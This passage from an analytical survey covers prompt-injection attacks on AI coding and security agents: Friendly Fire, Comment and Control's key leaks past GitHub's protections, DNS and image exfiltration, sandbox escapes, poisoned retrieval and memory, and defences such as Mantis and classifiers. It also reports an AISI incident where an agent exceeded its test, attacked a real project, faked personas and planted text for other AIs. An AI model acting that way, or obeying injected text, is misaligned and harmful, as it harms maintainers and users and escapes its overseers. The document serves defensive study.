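The AI Now Institute tested the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote it for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. An attacker could therefore plant one set of files in a library without knowing which of these models would review it. The institute reports that it repeated the attack successfully many times, but it published no success rate. The attack might work in nearly every run or in a minority of them, and the newer models might resist it more often than the older ones.

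The demonstration ended as soon as the hidden program started, so it didn't test whether an attacker could gain higher privileges or reach other machines. The Hacker News reports no known use of the attack by criminals. It also notes that the agent's commands ran directly on the computer, without a sandbox. A sandbox would have made the attack less useful, although sandboxes have flaws too.

Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's default settings would have blocked the attack. This is compatible with the experiment, which needed auto-review to be on. But someone who wants an agent to check dozens of libraries overnight has a good reason to change the defaults.

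The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it fell outside both companies' rules for reporting flaws. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* reports that neither company had answered its request for comment by publication.

Anthropic did respond to a related attack the following month. The security researcher Johann Rehberger took over Claude Code, which was running Claude Opus 5 in auto-mode, by asking it to summarise a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%. That is 10 or 11 successes in 15 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%. According to Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed, because auto-mode is "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort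 classifier" and doesn't guarantee security.

Other tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to security reviews. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla. Claude Code followed project set-up steps that looked routine but led it to fetch and run a program that gave the attacker remote control. In July, veganmosfet published *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 and Gpt-5.6-Sol*, in which both models downloaded and ran untrusted code after the user asked only for a summary of a project. The user had switched approvals off in that test, so no classifier could block the code. In August, veganmosfet got the same result from Opus 5 with auto-mode on, after a routine set-up command in a project that contained only a picture.

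These tests show that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were vulnerable to someone willing to refine an attack against them. None of the tests reused the Friendly Fire files, so they don't show whether that attack would still work on newer models. All the tests date from June to August 2026, and later models may do better or worse.

An outside expert accepted the Friendly Fire result but drew a narrower conclusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, who blames a common set-up in which one agent reads untrusted text, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems. Reading code for vulnerabilities requires only the ability to read untrusted text. An agent that could read the altered geopy but not run commands might have written a misleading report, but it couldn't have started the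 attacker's program.

### Reviewers that start automatically

Friendly Fire works only if someone asks an agent to review the library. On many projects on GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, nobody has to ask. Some projects use GitHub Actions, a feature that can run a program whenever someone proposes a code change (a pull request) or reports a problem (an issue), to start an AI agent that reviews the change or deals with the issue. On a public project, a stranger may therefore be able to start the agent and write part of its input with a single pull request or issue.

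In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, a set of attacks on three of these agents. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped with the work. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub confirmed the findings.

The first target was Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking pull requests. According to Guan's account, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the tool pasted each pull request's title directly into the prompt. It didn't limit which commands the agent could run, and the agent's process had access to the project's secret keys. Guan wrote a title that told the agent to look up these keys. The agent did so, and the tool published them as a "security finding" in a comment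 on the pull request. The keys also appeared in the tool's log, which outsiders can read but few people check.

A similar attack worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action. Guan's team opened an issue and added several comments, and the agent publicly posted its own access key.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack, because a person had to assign the issue to it. Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, so that person would see only a harmless request. GitHub had also added three protections outside the model, and Guan got past each of them:

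| Protection | How the keys got out |
|---|---|
| Remove secret keys from the environment in which the agent runs commands | Other programs on the same machine still held the keys, and the agent's commands could inspect them |
| Scan the agent's code changes for anything that looks like a key | The agent had encoded the keys, so they no longer had the usual format |
| Block connections to unapproved websites | GitHub itself was approved, so the agent published the keys there as part of a normal code change |

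Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid a $100 reward. Google paid $1,337. GitHub paid $500 and described the cause as a known limitation of its design.

The fixes were narrow. Anthropic blocked the one command that Guan used to find the keys and added security warnings to the documentation. It stated that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that another common command reveals the same information, but did not attempt a full attack on the repaired version. Google added more instructions to its agent's prompt. According to SecurityWeek, the Gemini agent kept the same tools, and Guan considers the Anthropic agent's access still too broad for a security reviewer.

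It isn't clear how many projects are exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secret keys from automated jobs when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project. Some projects override this default, but ThreatCluster doesn't count them. The default applies to pull requests, whereas the attacks on the Google and GitHub agents began with issues. Guan's demonstrations show that shipped products had this weakness, but without success rates they don't show how reliably an attacker could exploit it.

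### An AI agent that wrote text for other AI agents

In all of these attacks, a person decided to target an AI tool. In July 2026, an AI agent decided to do so without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed the case on 4 August.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the agents were supposed to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To measure what the models could do at their best, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, although one agent was behind most of the activity.

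That agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. It also sent messages and files meant to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Elsewhere it tried to plant instructions where it expected automated AI systems to find and follow them. LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026), which draws on AISI's longer technical report, adds that the agent worked out that an AI assistant helped run the project, and wrote a payload that the assistant could read but people would not see.

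The maintainer did not accept the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the project as myNetwork and credits Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, with warning the maintainer that the change would install malware. The agent responded by using one of its fake accounts to discredit Demir.

AISI reports that a member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, which contained it. LMG Security says the attack failed partly by luck, because the person who opened the code could not approve it. If the maintainer had examined it on their own laptop while logged in and using an AI assistant, the attacker would have had everything it needed.

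There is no evidence that the project's assistant ever followed the planted text. In another part of the incident, though, agents did follow a stranger's text. One of the agents under test posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The messages helped those agents with their assigned task, so this was not prompt injection as such. But in Friendly Fire, too, an agent finds text from an unknown author that seems to help with its task and acts on it.

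AISI cautions that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or whether the agent understood that its targets were real. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but similar behaviour also occurred in runs with correct instructions. For defenders, the incident shows that an AI agent can find out which AI tools a project uses, and write text for them, without a human attacker.

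### A website that attacks its tester

Penetration-testing agents are especially easy to mislead because their job is to find and exploit weaknesses, which involves running attack commands. An agent that reviews code has little need to run commands it finds in a file.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) exploited this weakness in CAI, an open-source framework for building such agents. Rynning had discovered the weakness and reported it to the project. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI.

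In their main example, the agent was told to test a web server that the researchers controlled. It first asked for basic information about the server and saw nothing unusual, then fetched the page. The page contained a note about a vulnerability, worded like a system message, with an encoded command for exploiting it. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability. It then decoded the command, which was a standard way to give one computer control of another, and prepared to run it. The researchers stopped the test there, less than 20 seconds after it began.

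The agent mistook the direction of the attack. A penetration tester often wants the target to run a command like this one because it gives the tester control of the target. Here, the command would have run on the tester's machine and given control of it to the target's owner. An agent that routinely sees such commands has less reason to treat one as suspicious.

CAI already wrapped text from web servers in markers that described it as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the markers made the page seem more trustworthy to the model, but they report no test without the markers. Some of their payloads included a fake end-of-data marker, like the forged structures that Pandey and Bhujang put in logs.

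The researchers tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. Plain commands worked every time, encoded commands worked in 39 of 40 attempts, and instructions hidden in comments worked in 7 of 10. The paper also gives a success rate of 100%, because each of the 14 versions worked at least once. All the results come from one framework, so they don't support the paper's claim that security agents in general are this vulnerable.

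One version made the agent send its own machine's settings, including an access key for a paid AI service, to the server. An attacker could set up a server that looks vulnerable, wait for security professionals to point their agents at it, and collect their keys.

### CAI's four-layer defence

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added a defence with four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Container | Runs the agent's commands in an isolated system that the user can throw away afterwards |
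| Check on web content | Blocks pages that match known injection patterns and labels the rest as data |
| Check on new files | Stops the agent from saving scripts that decode and run hidden commands |
| Checks on input and output | Use fixed patterns and an AI model to look for other injections, and block commands that would send out the machine's settings |

With the defence on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The defence added about 12 milliseconds of delay on average, and the researchers reported a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

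These figures are little guide to how the defence would handle an attack it hadn't seen before. The researchers tested it on the same 14 versions they had used to expose the weakness, and some of its rules look for phrases from those payloads. Even 14 new versions would have been a small test. If 19% of all possible versions could beat the defence, 14 chosen at random would still all fail about 5% of the time (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). An attacker would also read the rules, which are public because CAI is open source, and write something they don't cover rather than choose a version at random.

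Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning accept that the defence is fragile and expect new model abilities to create ways around it. The container is the layer that depends least on their particular payloads. It limits what an injected command can reach, provided the container software has no exploitable flaw, but it doesn't stop the agent from following the command.

### Using prompt injection for defence

If a malicious server can take over a penetration-testing agent, an honest server can do the same to a criminal's agent. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system built to do this. Pasquini and Kornaropoulos later worked on AIOpsDoom, which uses related methods for attack.

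Mantis runs decoys alongside a company's real services. One is a file server that lets anyone log in, and another is a login page with an obvious SQL injection flaw. Mantis sends its payload only after a visitor has exploited a decoy, which an ordinary visitor would have no reason to do. It also hides the payload from people, who would see a normal reply.

The wait has a second purpose, as the researchers found that an agent was easier to steer once it had made some progress with its attack. In their payload, they told the agent that it had almost succeeded and gave it a last step to complete, which worked better than telling it to ignore its instructions. They also found that agents tended to reject an obviously malicious command but would fetch a file and run it without looking inside.

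The defender can choose between two goals, called the counterstrike and the tarpit. In the counterstrike, the agent's last step gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. In the tarpit, the agent enters an endless fake file system whose folder names suggest passwords and backups. Mantis creates new folders as the agent goes deeper. It can also list thousands of them at once, which raises the attacker's bill for using the model. None of the agents in the tests turned back, although a person would soon realise something was wrong.

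Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three publicly available penetration-testing agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines from HackTheBox, a training site for hackers, each with a real weakness that Mantis left unrepaired. An agent succeeded if it broke into the machine within 30 rounds. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 134 of 150 runs, or 89%. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of 450 runs, and the defender achieved the chosen goal in about 95%.

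Most failures occurred because the agent never received the payload. The login page required a correctly written SQL injection, and an agent that got this wrong several times sometimes gave up and attacked a real service. The file server needed only an anonymous login, so it worked more reliably.

The researchers chose practice machines that were all rated "very easy" to make the defence's job difficult. An agent could break into one in about six rounds, which left Mantis little time to distract it. But these agents were also good at spotting simple, familiar weaknesses like those in the decoys. A more selective attacker might ignore the decoys. Anyone who knows about Mantis could tell an agent to avoid servers with anonymous logins, or have another program remove hidden text from replies. The researchers tested neither countermeasure.

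The other reason to treat the 95% figure with caution is that both models date from 2024. Newer models have resisted many simple payloads, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in LogJack. Opus 5's failures in August 2026 suggest that a refined version of Mantis might still work, but no results for Mantis on such models are available.

The counterstrike also raises legal and ethical questions, even when the attacker struck first, and the computer the defender breaks into may belong to an innocent company that the attacker has already compromised. An attacker can also run the agent in a sandbox, which leaves the defender in control of very little. For these reasons, Pasquini and colleagues present the tarpit as the more widely usable option.

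Mantis also cannot tell a criminal's agent from an authorised one. It assumes that anyone who exploits a decoy has bad intent, but a penetration tester hired by the company would exploit the decoy too. A company that uses both Mantis and penetration-testing agents would have to tell its testers which services to avoid, or Mantis could take over their machines.

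## Which weaknesses lie in the system around the model?

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the software around the model. Known weaknesses there include permitted network tools that leak data, settings files that an attacker can rewrite, false reference material and faulty sandboxes. Some let an attacker in without any prompt injection. Many teams rely on a person to catch the attacks that get through, but in the best available trial, nearly half of analysts accepted a false all-clear from an AI tool.

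### Leaks through permitted tools

An agent that has read a secret can leak it through any tool that contacts the internet. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a report each day on flaws in AI tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises the first fifteen.

One flaw was in Claude Code, which asked the user before running most commands but had a short list of pre-approved ones, including commands that look up a network address. To find a website, a computer queries the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and the query reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent look up a name that began with an encoded password and ended with the attacker's domain. The attacker's server would record the whole name. Lookup commands seem safe to pre-approve because they change nothing on the user's computer.

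Images can leak data too. Many chat programs display a picture if the model's answer contains its address. If the model puts a secret into that address, the program sends the secret out when it fetches the picture, without the user clicking anything. ChatGPT fetched images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to Microsoft's cloud service, where anyone can rent storage and read the log of requests to it. Aonan Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot Agent used a similar gap.

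According to Willison, vendors had not fixed an alarming number of these flaws after 90 or 120 days, mostly where a fix would have made the product much less useful.

### Output that another program trusts

The image leak works because a program acts on the model's answer without checking it. The code editor Cursor had the same weakness when it drew diagrams that its model wrote in Mermaid, a text format for diagrams. A Mermaid diagram can include an image from any address, so an injected instruction could make the model write a diagram that sent data to the attacker when the editor loaded the image.

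In security work, the receiving program may be a firewall. *AuthRank* (2025) describes systems in which a model reads threat intelligence (reports about attackers and their methods) and extracts signs of an attack, such as hostile network addresses, which then go to other security systems. If a firewall blocks every address it receives, a fake report that lists the address of the company's payment provider would cause it to block the provider. Checking the format of the model's output wouldn't prevent this, because the provider's address is a valid address.

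People may not spot the fake report either. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a test in which ten professional threat hunters judged fake intelligence to be genuine about as often as they did authentic intelligence. With only ten people, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Planted connectors and altered settings

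Coding agents usually have a settings file that lists the outside tools they can use and the commands that need no approval. In one of Rehberger's attacks, injected text made GitHub Copilot edit this file so that every later command was approved automatically. The attack required only permission to write files, which coding agents nearly always have.

Malicious code can change the same file without prompt injection. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analyses a group of npm packages from February 2026 with names similar to those of popular packages. The malicious packages stole passwords and keys directly, then installed a small MCP server on the victim's computer and added it to the settings of any AI coding assistant they found, including Claude Code and Cursor.

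An MCP server gives the model a written description of each tool it offers. In one attack, the attackers added an instruction to every description. It told the model to read the user's keys and pass them to the tool without mentioning this to the user, who would see none of it.

The planted server saved whatever it received in a file on the victim's disk, and Raj found no code that sent the file to the attacker. This part of the attack may have been unfinished, or the attackers may have planned to collect the file later. They already had other ways to steal data, so the server would mainly have helped them stay on the victim's machine. It remains in the assistant's settings after the victim deletes the package, and it could collect keys that the victim creates afterwards.

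A scanner sold by Raj's employer, Endor Labs, flagged these packages two to five minutes after publication. It relied on conventional signs, including a large scrambled file in each package that decoded and ran itself.

### Sandboxes with holes

A sandbox should limit the damage when an agent runs an attacker's program, but at least three escape flaws in Claude Code's sandbox became public in 2026. All three have a severity score of 7.7 out of 10.

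OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes the simplest of these weaknesses. Claude Code's sandbox protected one settings file but left another unprotected if it didn't exist when the session began. A malicious program inside the sandbox could create the missing file containing a command, and Claude Code would run that command outside the sandbox the next time it started.

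*CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in Claude Code that involved two programs. A program in the sandbox could create a symlink, a kind of shortcut, to a place outside the project folder, but couldn't write there itself. Claude Code's main program ran outside the sandbox, and when it wrote to a path that included the symlink, it followed the link without asking the user. The attacker could then change files almost anywhere on the machine. NVD adds that an attacker needed prompt injection to exploit this reliably, because something had to make the agent run the sandboxed program.

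The AI Now Institute cited both flaws as a reason not to rely on a sandbox against attacks like Friendly Fire. But neither would have worked in the institute's own tests, which used version 2.1.116 and later, because Anthropic had fixed them in versions 2.1.2 and 2.1.64. A third flaw might have worked on the oldest of those tested versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes an escape through Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project. This flaw affected versions from 2.1.38 until 2.1.163.

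An operator who uses a sandbox therefore has to install the fixes and expect more flaws.

### A conventional bug in an AI reviewer

CodeRabbit, a popular AI service that reviews pull requests, had a serious flaw that did not involve prompt injection. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) explains how Kudelski Security found it.

Besides using a model, CodeRabbit runs dozens of ordinary code-checking tools on each pull request. One of them, RuboCop, can load extra code named in a settings file, and CodeRabbit took that file from the project under review. In a private test project, Amiet opened a pull request containing a settings file that named a program Amiet had written. RuboCop ran the program on CodeRabbit's server. CodeRabbit normally ran such tools in a sandbox, but it had not done so for RuboCop.

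The program sent back the server's environment variables, which included passwords, keys for AI services and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. With the app's key, an attacker could have read and changed the code of CodeRabbit's customers, including private projects. Amiet puts the number of exposed projects at one million, but that is the total CodeRabbit reviews, and some of those are probably on other platforms, where the GitHub key wouldn't work. The exposure was still large, because the app had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub.

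CodeRabbit's model posted a comment correctly warning that a pull request contained a critical security risk, but the service around it ran the malicious code. Making the model more resistant to prompt injection would not have prevented this.

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that the company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the exposed keys within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. It also says that the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. Qodo, a competing review service, reports in *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* that it fixed a similar flaw, which could have allowed remote code execution, and found no sign that attackers had used it.

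### Poisoned knowledge and memory

Many security agents look up information before they act. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. For a newly discovered vulnerability, those documents may be blog posts and code samples from strangers, so an attacker can publish false information for agents to retrieve.

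In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested this on 11 real vulnerabilities. For each one, they wrote a technical article containing a false claim, for example that a built-in protection blocks the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the claim for all three well-documented vulnerabilities. It accepted the claim for seven of the eight that had become public after its training data ended. The exception was a flaw in the database program Redis. Opus 4.6 had learned enough about Redis to reject the claim, which an older Claude model had accepted.

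An agent that relies on such an article may report to its operator that a dangerous vulnerability is harmless, or waste time on an attack that can't work. Each article took 30 to 60 minutes to write and could mislead every agent that retrieved it.

The difference seems to come from what the agent can check. In hacking exercises, agents usually rejected a false claim when the source code they had contradicted it. They accepted claims about how other software behaves while running, which the code neither confirmed nor contradicted. Park and colleagues sorted the claims into categories partly by looking at which ones the models had accepted, so the categories describe these results better than they predict new ones. None of the agents tried to check the software's exact version or test its behaviour. An agent that did so might reject more false claims.

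Acceptance fell from 100% to about zero in five exercises when the researchers told the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it couldn't. This worked because the agent could fall back on the source code. Retrieving several documents also helped, but only when a correct one existed, and an attacker could adapt by publishing several false articles that agree with each other. The researchers didn't test this.

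Some agents save notes for later sessions, and attackers can poison these too. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists three research attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an agent's memory and so influence what it later retrieves, plans or does. An attacker might, for example, plant a record in a SOC agent's memory that lists a certain address as belonging to an approved tester. The agent could then dismiss every later alert about that address.

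### Invented and exaggerated findings

A model can also waste defenders' time without an attacker, by reporting problems that are trivial or don't exist. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained throughout 2025 about worthless AI-written vulnerability reports, and on 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

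The reports then improved a great deal. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April nearly every report showed signs of AI use, but junk was no longer a problem. About 15% to 16% of reports described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024. But the number of reports kept rising, and in May Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* put it at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Long, detailed and mostly sensible reports also take longer to assess than obvious nonsense.

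In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security impact | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

Only four of the 45 findings described a problem that didn't exist, so exaggeration was much more common than invention. The last finding was dangerous, though, because its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the share they confirmed. The work took the team days, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

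*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent that investigates security incidents. The agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks but raised an alarm in 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). This false alarm rate is within the range the study gives for human SOC analysts.

The burden of false alarms depends on how rare real attacks are. In the benchmark, 60% of cases were real attacks. If only 1% of 10,000 alerts were real and the agent's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 97 attacks and raise about 2,600 false alarms, or about 27 for each attack it flagged. After hours of false alarms, an analyst may be less inclined to question the agent when it labels an alert harmless.

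### What the human reviewer catches

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias varies with the task, the tool's design and how accountable the user is.

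Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The practitioners described a shift in concern from false alarms to attacks they would miss by relying on a model. They kept bringing up prompt injection, which the interviewers had left off their list of risks.

The most relevant experiment is Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional analysts classified reported emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for it. A control group of 52 worked without AI, and a third group saw the emails in the agent's order but knew nothing about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added some. To make a phishing email look harmless, Bono changed the verdict and replaced the reason with the one given for a similar, genuine email.

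| Email and verdict | Measure | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct verdict | Analyst called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct verdict | Analyst called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, false "malicious" verdict | Analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, false "not malicious" verdict | Analyst called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

A false all-clear raised the share of analysts who missed the threat from 17% to 46%. Each person saw one such email, so the 46% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. False alarms had no clear effect.

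The analysts had some reason to trust the agent, because Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The order of the emails may also have contributed, since emails the agent had labeled "malicious" came first and the dangerous one was hidden among harmless ones later in the queue.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails that the agent considers harmless, since they mostly agree with it anyway. Microsoft's product already closed such emails without review at the time of the study. With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, so the time saved is large. Skipping the review makes sense if the agent's mistakes are rare accidents, but an attacker who can manipulate the verdict can choose which email the agent gets wrong. In the trial, 54% of analysts still caught the agent's false all-clear, which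 would go unnoticed without a review.

The effect of wrong advice seems smaller in some other fields. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of medical experts examining tissue images, the experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the share among those with wrong advice must be higher.

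A written explanation doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 analysts and 12 students triage alerts with four styles of explanation. Participants were right 71% of the time with a short written reason, and 82% with a confidence bar and a reason they could choose to open. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. With 24 people and four alerts per style, these figures are rough. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A log summary is not easy to check in that sense.

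*Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote code with a deliberately manipulated assistant. Of the 21 participants, 17 missed both kinds of vulnerability that the assistant inserted. Only two reported anything odd. One submitted the vulnerable code anyway, and the other submitted clean code but blamed the oddity on text left over from a previous participant.

No published study appears to have measured how well analysts perform when an injection has altered the log summary they read. Pandey and Bhujang simulated an "analyst", but it stood in for the language model rather than a person, and its results matched the real model's poorly. Bono's trial is the closest substitute, but its participants could open the email themselves. An analyst who reads a summary that omits the attack may see no reason to open the log.

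## How much do filters, careful prompts and better-trained models help?

Filters, careful prompts and better-trained models stop most crude injections, and training has helped the most. In general tests, attacks on the best current models succeed at most about one time in ten. These defences are much weaker against text that reads like ordinary operational advice, and against an attacker who refines an attack for one target. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in a test that Anthropic commissioned, but Johann Rehberger then took it over in 60% to 80% of tries.

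### Marking data as untrusted

The simplest defence is to put tags around the untrusted text and warn the model not to trust it. An attacker who can guess the closing tag can include it in the payload, so that the text after it seems to come from the operator. Software can prevent this by choosing a random tag for each prompt, or by encoding any characters in the data that could form a tag.

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) proposed stronger ways to mark untrusted text. One method puts a special character between all the words, so that even a sentence deep inside a long document looks different from the operator's text. Another encodes the whole text, and the model decodes it while reading. The researchers reported that attack success rates fell from above 50% to below 2%.

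A mark can show the model where text came from, but not whether it is true. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, tags and a warning protected labels from forged notes far better than they protected summaries. A triage model also can't ignore all marked text, because it closes most false alarms based on an innocent explanation in a field, such as an engineer's reason for a change. An attacker can write in the same field.

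### Wording the instructions

Instructions help most when they limit what the model may do. In LogJack, Shah tried six payloads for remote code execution five times on each of eight models, which makes 240 trials for each set of instructions:

| What the instructions said about fixes | Trials in which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| The model can investigate and fix problems | 108 of 240 |
| The model should carry out any fix it identifies | 114 of 240 |
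| The model must not carry out fixes | 8 of 240 |

Pushing the models to act made little difference overall, because the milder wording already let them choose whether to act. But successful attacks on GPT-4o rose from 22 in 30 to 28, while those on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 29 to 19. The two Claude models never ran any of these payloads, whatever the instructions.

Seven of the eight attacks that succeeded despite the ban were against Llama. With the ban, the company also loses the automatic repairs it may have bought the agent for.

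### Scrubbing suspicious words

A scrubber deletes known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, before the model reads the text. It takes little compute, behaves predictably, and catches payloads that attackers copy from each other. But it can't catch every rewording or translation, and it can miss payloads split across several log entries, like those that Karanjai and colleagues tested.

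Scrubbing also destroys evidence. A sentence addressed to a language model has no legitimate purpose in a user agent field, so it is one of the clearest signs of an attack in a log. If the scrubber removes it silently, the model doesn't see that sign. Blanking the entire field is worse, because an attacker could include a suspicious phrase to make the scrubber hide the attack code next to it. A better design keeps the original log, notes the removal in the model's copy and raises an alert.

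### Why classifiers miss ordinary-looking advice

An injection classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that estimates how likely a text is to contain an injection. Its developers train it on examples of injections and harmless text. The operator picks a threshold above which the software blocks the text or raises an alert. Unlike a scrubber, a classifier can recognise a new phrase that resembles the injections in its training data.

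Shah attributes the poor results of such filters in LogJack to their training data. Developers trained them mostly on blunt commands, so they look for text meant to take over a conversation. An injected log line with a time stamp, an error level and a company procedure number looks much more like the harmless training examples. Shah calls this "contextual camouflage".

The filters did detect the same payloads without the surrounding log text, which suggests a partial remedy. Software can parse a log entry into its fields, so it could send each free-text field to the classifier separately. Shah didn't test this approach, which would prevent the log's formatting from hiding payloads but make payloads split across fields harder to notice.

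Better training examples can't solve the whole problem, because the text alone often doesn't show whether it is an attack. An honest engineer and an attacker can both write, in exactly the same words, that a service needs a certain permission to work again. The difference is who wrote the sentence and whether it is true, and a classifier given only the sentence can't determine either. It will either block the real advice along with the attack or let both through.

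Checking the model's output is somewhat easier. Shah found that filters partly succeeded when they examined the commands a model was about to run, because dangerous commands contain recognisable patterns even when the reason given for them sounds innocent. Filters have no such pattern to look for when a model's summary leaves out an attack.

Attackers can evade classifiers in commercial products too. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in 2025, let an outsider steal a company's data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report that getting past Microsoft's own injection classifier was one of several steps in the attack.

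### What false alarms cost

Security teams routinely handle hostile text, so a classifier that screens their input can't treat such text as rare, as one for an office assistant can. Firewall logs contain fragments of database attacks, reported emails contain urgent demands, and threat reports quote attack payloads. Most of this text targets a database or a person rather than a language model. A classifier has to learn that difference, but chatbot conversations provide few examples of it for training.

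Suppose a company passes 100,000 log entries a day to a model, and ten of them contain injection payloads. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, or roughly 110 for each injection it catches. If the software blocks flagged entries, the model never reads those 1,000. Entries with attack code, which the model is there to find, would probably be overrepresented among them. An attacker could even try to set off the classifier to keep the model from analyzing an entry, as others do by provoking refusals.

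Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more payloads through. For security data, the classifier's score is usually more useful as one more warning sign than as a reason to block input. Koi's scanner did something like this with the fake npm add-on, whose injected text gave it away.

Some vendors loosen their filters against misuse for verified customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Security organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which should refuse less legitimate security work. But those safeguards concern misuse by the customer, so loosening them doesn't make the model better at resisting injected text.

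### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to prioritize instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) described the basic method. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, then text from tools, web pages and files. Hidden markers in the prompt identify the source of each part.

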